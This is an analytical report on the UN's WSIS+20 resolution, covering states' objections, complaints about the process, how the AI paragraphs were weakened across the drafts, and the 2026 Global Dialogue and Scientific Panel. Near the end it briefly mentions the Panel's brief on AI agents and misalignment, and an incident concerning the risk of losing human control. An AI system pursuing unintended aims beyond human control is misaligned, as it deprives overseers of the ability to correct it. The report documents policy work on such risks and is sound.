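The transcript contains some errors. It records Russia as rejecting paragraph 119, a general paragraph about follow-up. Russia was complaining about the human rights office, so it probably meant paragraph 112, where governments recall the office's work on the action lines. The transcript also records the United States as defending "audio speech", which should almost certainly be "odious speech". Kleinwächter writes that the United States rejected every reference to the Sustainable Development Goals, but the transcript of its statement does not mention them.

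In Rev4, the co-facilitators rewrote the list of countries needing particular attention and added the phrase that Israel rejected, which was in neither Rev2 nor Rev3. Israel argued that the phrase's only purpose was to attack Israel. The United States did not reject the phrase outright, but said that its meaning depended on the situation.

Iran's reservations matter more than Saudi Arabia's complaint about "community networks" (networks that local people build and run for themselves), a term that the ITU has not defined. Iran withdrew from the entire human rights section. In paragraph 76 governments promise to refrain from Internet shutdowns, and Iran specifically excluded any commitment there that conflicted with its laws, policies or values. The resolution is not legally binding, but Iran's public reservation will make it harder for other governments to hold it to that promise.

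### Complaints about the process

Iran, Israel, India and the G77 all complained that the last stage of the talks lacked transparency. Israel also alleged incompetence and said that the process had damaged trust among governments and with the UN Secretariat. Civil society groups had complained for months about closed meetings, but these governments had been entitled to attend them.

The G77 called for "equal sharing of information among all members", which implies that some delegations knew more than others. This fits Kleinwächter's account of private talks with the governments that had broken silence. By negotiating this way, the co-facilitators gave the objectors more attention than the governments that had been ready to accept Rev3. Afnic praised the review's openness, but it was referring to the months of consultations with stakeholders.

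Kleinwächter defends the result on different grounds. In a CircleID article, Kleinwächter calls the document the lowest level at which adversaries could agree, and suggests that its weakness was probably a strength because a modest text preserved the framework and governments could strengthen it when relations improved. Kleinwächter also thinks the co-facilitators were wise to keep digital taxation, cybercrime and autonomous weapons away from the centre of the talks. Israel had heard such arguments before, and mocked the idea that a text must be good if nobody is happy with it.

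Kleinwächter's argument is a good defence of a modest text, but not of the way governments reached it. They had known the meeting date since March but still left most of the disputed wording to the last week, when the shortage of time made private bargaining hard to avoid.

The G77 has more than 130 members, a clear majority of the Assembly, so it could have won a vote on stronger wording about finance or sanctions if it had stayed together. Instead, it joined the consensus, telling the Assembly that it did so out of commitment to multilateralism and to keep the UN process united. Joining also made practical sense, because developing countries would have gained little from a financing plan that the likely donors had voted against.

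## How the paragraphs on artificial intelligence changed, and what followed in 2026

The General Assembly settled the main questions about how the UN would deal with AI three days before the co-facilitators released the zero draft. On 26 August 2025 it adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The resolution created the two bodies that the Global Digital Compact had called for. The experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. At the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state, governments discuss policy with companies, civil society and academics. IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025) traces both ideas to an advisory body that the Secretary-General set up in 2023.

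The WSIS negotiators therefore had little left to design. Their section on AI mostly dealt with two smaller matters: how strongly to endorse the new bodies, and how the UN should help developing countries acquire AI skills. The section shrank from six paragraphs to four.

| | Zero draft | Rev1 | Rev2 | Rev3 | Rev4 and final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 97–102 | 81–85 | 83–87 | 84–87 | 84–87 |
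| Statement on AI's effects on society | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Who sets up the fellowship and research schemes | Secretary-General | Secretary-General | UN working group on AI | Working group and action line agencies | Working group, consulting action line agencies |
| Mapping of existing training, with a report to the Dialogue | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Compact's approach to AI | "Reaffirm" | "Reaffirm" | "Reaffirm" | "Reaffirm" | "Note" |
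| The Scientific Panel | "Welcome" | "Welcome" | "Welcome" | "Welcome" | "Note" |
| The Global Dialogue | "Welcome" | "Welcome" | "Welcome" | "Welcome" | "Welcome" |

### The missing paragraph on AI's effects

The zero draft, which ITU published, opened its AI section with paragraph 97, in which governments would have noted that they expected AI to affect many aspects of human societies. They would also have acknowledged concerns about its effects on employment, labour, the environment, human rights and "information integrity", meaning the reliability of public information. The co-facilitators, Lokaale and Janina, cut the paragraph from Rev1 while shortening the whole document and never restored it.

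Some of these concerns remain elsewhere in the UN General Assembly's final text. In paragraph 34, governments expect AI to change the labour market. In paragraph 43, they worry about rising demand for energy and water, and list the rapid growth of AI among the causes, alongside data centres and device manufacturing. In paragraph 13, which covers "emerging technologies" in general, they recognise "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", and the need for human oversight.

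But no sentence in the resolution now connects AI by name with harm to human rights or public information. The human rights section refers only to "digital and emerging technologies". Governments can easily interpret that phrase to include AI, so the practical loss is small. Still, it is odd that the section headed "Artificial intelligence" mentions no risks from AI.

The co-facilitators also softened the wording on jobs. In the zero draft, governments expected AI and automation to displace "some professional, clerical and manual types of work". Rev1 described this as a potential effect and balanced it with a reference to new jobs. It also added that AI should complement human labour, "safeguarding employment rights and welfare". The final text omits both the three kinds of work and the safeguard. It replaces "concerned" with "determined" in describing governments' intention to ensure that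 AI complements human labour, but includes no measure for doing so.

The AI section sets no rules for the companies that develop AI. It does not require them to test a system before release, disclose how it works or report accidents. Paragraph 71 comes closest to imposing a duty. In it, governments call upon the private sector to build respect for human rights into all new digital technologies and to provide remedies for abuses. In paragraph 70, governments commit themselves to safeguards and effective oversight. Both paragraphs cover AI but are not specific to it, and neither is legally binding.

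### From a request to the Secretary-General to a mapping exercise

In the zero draft, the co-facilitators asked the Secretary-General for a research programme to increase expertise in developing countries, and for a fellowship to teach government officials enough about AI to take part in international talks on governing it. Both had to fit within existing resources. Rev1 kept the two requests and added that the research programme should support the Scientific Panel.

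In Rev2, published by UN DESA (2025), the co-facilitators passed both tasks to the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence. ITU describes this as a group of more than 50 UN entities, which a UN coordinating committee set up in October 2020 to make the UN's AI work more consistent. The choice was sensible because the members already run AI training. But it also made responsibility less clear, because the Secretary-General answers to the Assembly for requests it addresses to him, while the members of such a large group can easily leave a task to one another.

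The co-facilitators changed the task in Rev3, the United Nations draft of 11 December. They now "encouraged" the working group and the agencies responsible for the WSIS action lines to map existing UN training on AI, identify gaps and fill them. They kept a research fellowship as one way to fill the gaps, but reduced the fellowship for officials to "targeted capacity building". They also set a deadline for the working group, which was to report to the first Global Dialogue in 2026.

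Two days later, in the draft called Rev4, Lokaale and Janina restored the fellowship for officials and replaced "encourage" with the firmer "call upon". The revised text became paragraph 86 of the resolution. It is still weaker than the zero draft, in which the fellowship was a separate request. In the final text, the fellowship is one example of how the working group might fill the gaps it finds, so UN agencies that already offer fellowships can argue that they have done much of what governments asked.

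Funding was a problem throughout. Rev1 mentioned a United Nations report on voluntary ways to pay for AI training and equipment in poorer countries, in which the Secretary-General warned that progress was uneven despite many financing announcements. In Rev2, the co-facilitators dropped the reference and instead encouraged international partnerships to widen access to open AI models, training data and computing power, but they didn't say who would pay for them. In Rev4, they removed the words "within existing mandates and resources" from the paragraph on the fellowship, but no new money followed. The Secretariat's cost estimate, in the Digital Watch transcript, covered only the paragraphs on the IGF.

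### What "note" means

Diplomats choose the opening verb of a UN paragraph carefully because it shows how strongly governments support what follows. Governments that "reaffirm" an agreement repeat it as their own commitment. "Welcome" expresses approval. "Note", the verb used for the human rights office's advice, is neutral, so a government can accept the sentence even if it dislikes what is being noted.

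The drafts through Rev3 had governments reaffirm the Compact's approach to AI and welcome the Scientific Panel. In Rev4 the co-facilitators replaced both verbs with "note", but kept "welcome" for the Global Dialogue. They also changed the Compact's "approach" to "approaches", which sounds less like a single agreed policy. They made the same changes in the paragraph on data governance, so the changes were probably aimed at the Compact as a whole more than at its treatment of AI.

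This pattern closely matches the position of the United States, whose statement on 17 December opposed references to the Compact and the Panel by name but did not mention the Dialogue. Rev4 followed private talks with governments that had broken silence, so the new verbs look like a concession to the United States, though it still rejected the references.

The weaker verbs did not affect whether the Panel would exist, because resolution 79/325 had already established it. They may matter more in later negotiations. UN diplomats often reuse wording from earlier texts, arguing that everyone has already accepted it, and Israel complained about this practice on the day of the adoption. A government that wants a less supportive reference to the Compact can now cite this one.

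### What governments said about AI

The United States also objected to the fellowship and the research programme. It told the Assembly that everyone had a responsibility to make AI benefit all citizens, but that "more bureaucracy" would not achieve this. The objection is hard to reconcile with paragraph 86, in which governments only asked existing agencies to map their existing courses and gave them no extra money. If anything, the mapping should help to expose duplication.

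India took the opposite view, saying the fellowship and research programmes could be "a game-changer" for developing countries. It wanted further cooperation on AI training, particularly for the countries with the least capacity. India was surely too optimistic about a fellowship with no budget, but its support shows that the paragraph met a real demand.

The G77 and China regretted that the final text did not call for the specific reporting they had requested on how automation and AI affect labour and employment. This is the strongest of the complaints about the AI provisions. Governments expressed determination to protect human labour and requested reports on digital finance, statistics and progress under each action line, but the only report they requested on AI concerned training.

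IT for Change, the NGO that had argued for levies on technology companies, raised a different concern about labour that afternoon. Its speaker described a worker in India who folds hand towels hundreds of times a day while wearing a camera on their head, to produce training data for AI. The group wanted an "international AI constitution" and a global body to assess new technologies. Neither idea appears in the resolution, which governments adopted less than two hours later.

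### The mapping after the adoption

The working group has carried out at least part of paragraph 86. A page on the UN's AI training hub, run by ITU, is presented as the response to that paragraph. It outlines current and planned UN activities, including training programmes, mentoring and research placements. It also covers fellowships within the UN system, such as one for women in AI at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

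Such a list is useful to officials looking for a course. It is unclear whether the working group used it to identify gaps, or whether the group set up the new paragraph 86 fellowship for government officials, which India had praised. No record of the fellowship has emerged.

There is also no clear record of the report that the working group was to give at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026. The main published accounts of the meeting do not mention one. The organisers published a Co-Chairs' Summary, and the abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* refers to capacity-building several times but does not mention the mapping or the fellowship. This is fairly weak evidence, since a short account of a large meeting could easily leave out a routine report from UN agencies, but if the working group did report, it attracted little attention.

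### The first Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel

The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia as co-chairs. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Secretary-General António Guterres told them that AI was advancing "at runaway speed" and named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

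The co-chairs reported four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI holds great promise for development, but governments must weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Differences in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and benefit from AI.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
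- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would dispute any of these points, partly because of how the Dialogue works. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes that it is a discussion forum with no binding outputs. Governments do not negotiate the Co-Chairs' Summary, so they avoid a fight like the one over the WSIS text, but the summary also carries less political weight. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, overstates the outcome, because the conference as a whole did not negotiate any such call.

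Some participants in that summer's other AI meetings were more specific. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes child safety commitments from one such meeting, including adapting chatbots' language to a child's age and coordinating measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material. That framework was for advanced economies, however. The UN's advantage is that countries with little AI industry of their own can also take part.

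The Scientific Panel has produced more tangible work. Its 40 experts wrote a preliminary report in three months and presented it on the first day of the Dialogue. They warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with advances in AI capabilities. UNRIC's *Library Backgrounder Artificial Intelligence*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, dates the report to 1 June and lists a shorter brief from September. The brief covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, and misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It cites an incident involving the companies OpenAI and Hugging Face as evidence on the risk of losing human control.

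None of this depended on the WSIS resolution, and the weakening of its wording on the Panel from "welcome" to "note" evidently did not slow the Panel's work. In December 2025 governments wrote of risks "not yet fully known", and within nine months the Panel was publishing on one of them in detail.

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's President appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea to chair it. The Panel's next annual report will inform the discussion.

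### Funding, the road map and the reviews to come

Outside the AI section, governments gave UN bodies several tasks with deadlines:

| Due | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 session of the CSTD | Joint road map for WSIS and the Compact | UN Group on the Information Society |
| September 2026, end of the Assembly's 80th session | Proposal for sustainable IGF funding | Secretary-General |
| 2027 session of the CSTD | Recommendations on finance for digital development | Task force set up by the ITU |
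| 2027 session of the CSTD | Plans for each action line, with possible targets | Agencies that facilitate the action lines |
| 2027 session of the CSTD | Review of digital statistics and how the UN compiles them | Partnership on Measuring ICT for Development |

The road map is the main response to the overlap between WSIS and the Compact, but the co-facilitators made it less ambitious early on. In the zero draft, its purpose was to "integrate" the Compact's commitments into the WSIS structure. From Rev1 onwards, it was only to strengthen "coherence" between the two, which leaves both sets of meetings and reports in place.

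In April 2026, ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* quoted the requests for the road map and the finance task force but gave no results for either. The task force has until 2027 to finish, so its lack of results is unsurprising. The proposal on funding the IGF had an earlier deadline and arguably matters more, but any proposal needs governments' agreement before it can raise money.

Governments will also review progress on WSIS every two years instead of annually. The co-facilitators kept the annual review through Rev2 and changed it in Rev3. The Secretary-General's report to the CSTD now follows the same two-year cycle.

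The Assembly will hold a high-level meeting on the Compact during the session that opens in September 2027. Governments encouraged discussion there of whether the Compact and WSIS are working together better, so they will argue again at that meeting about how to combine the two. In 2030 the WSIS+20 resolution will contribute to the review of the 2030 Agenda.

The next full review of WSIS is due in 2035. Bangladesh told the Assembly in December 2025 that it expected "many more things" to happen in technology within two to three years, and that the next review might concern entirely different subjects. Governments that want to revise what they said about AI before then will probably use the annual Dialogue or the 2027 meeting on the Compact.
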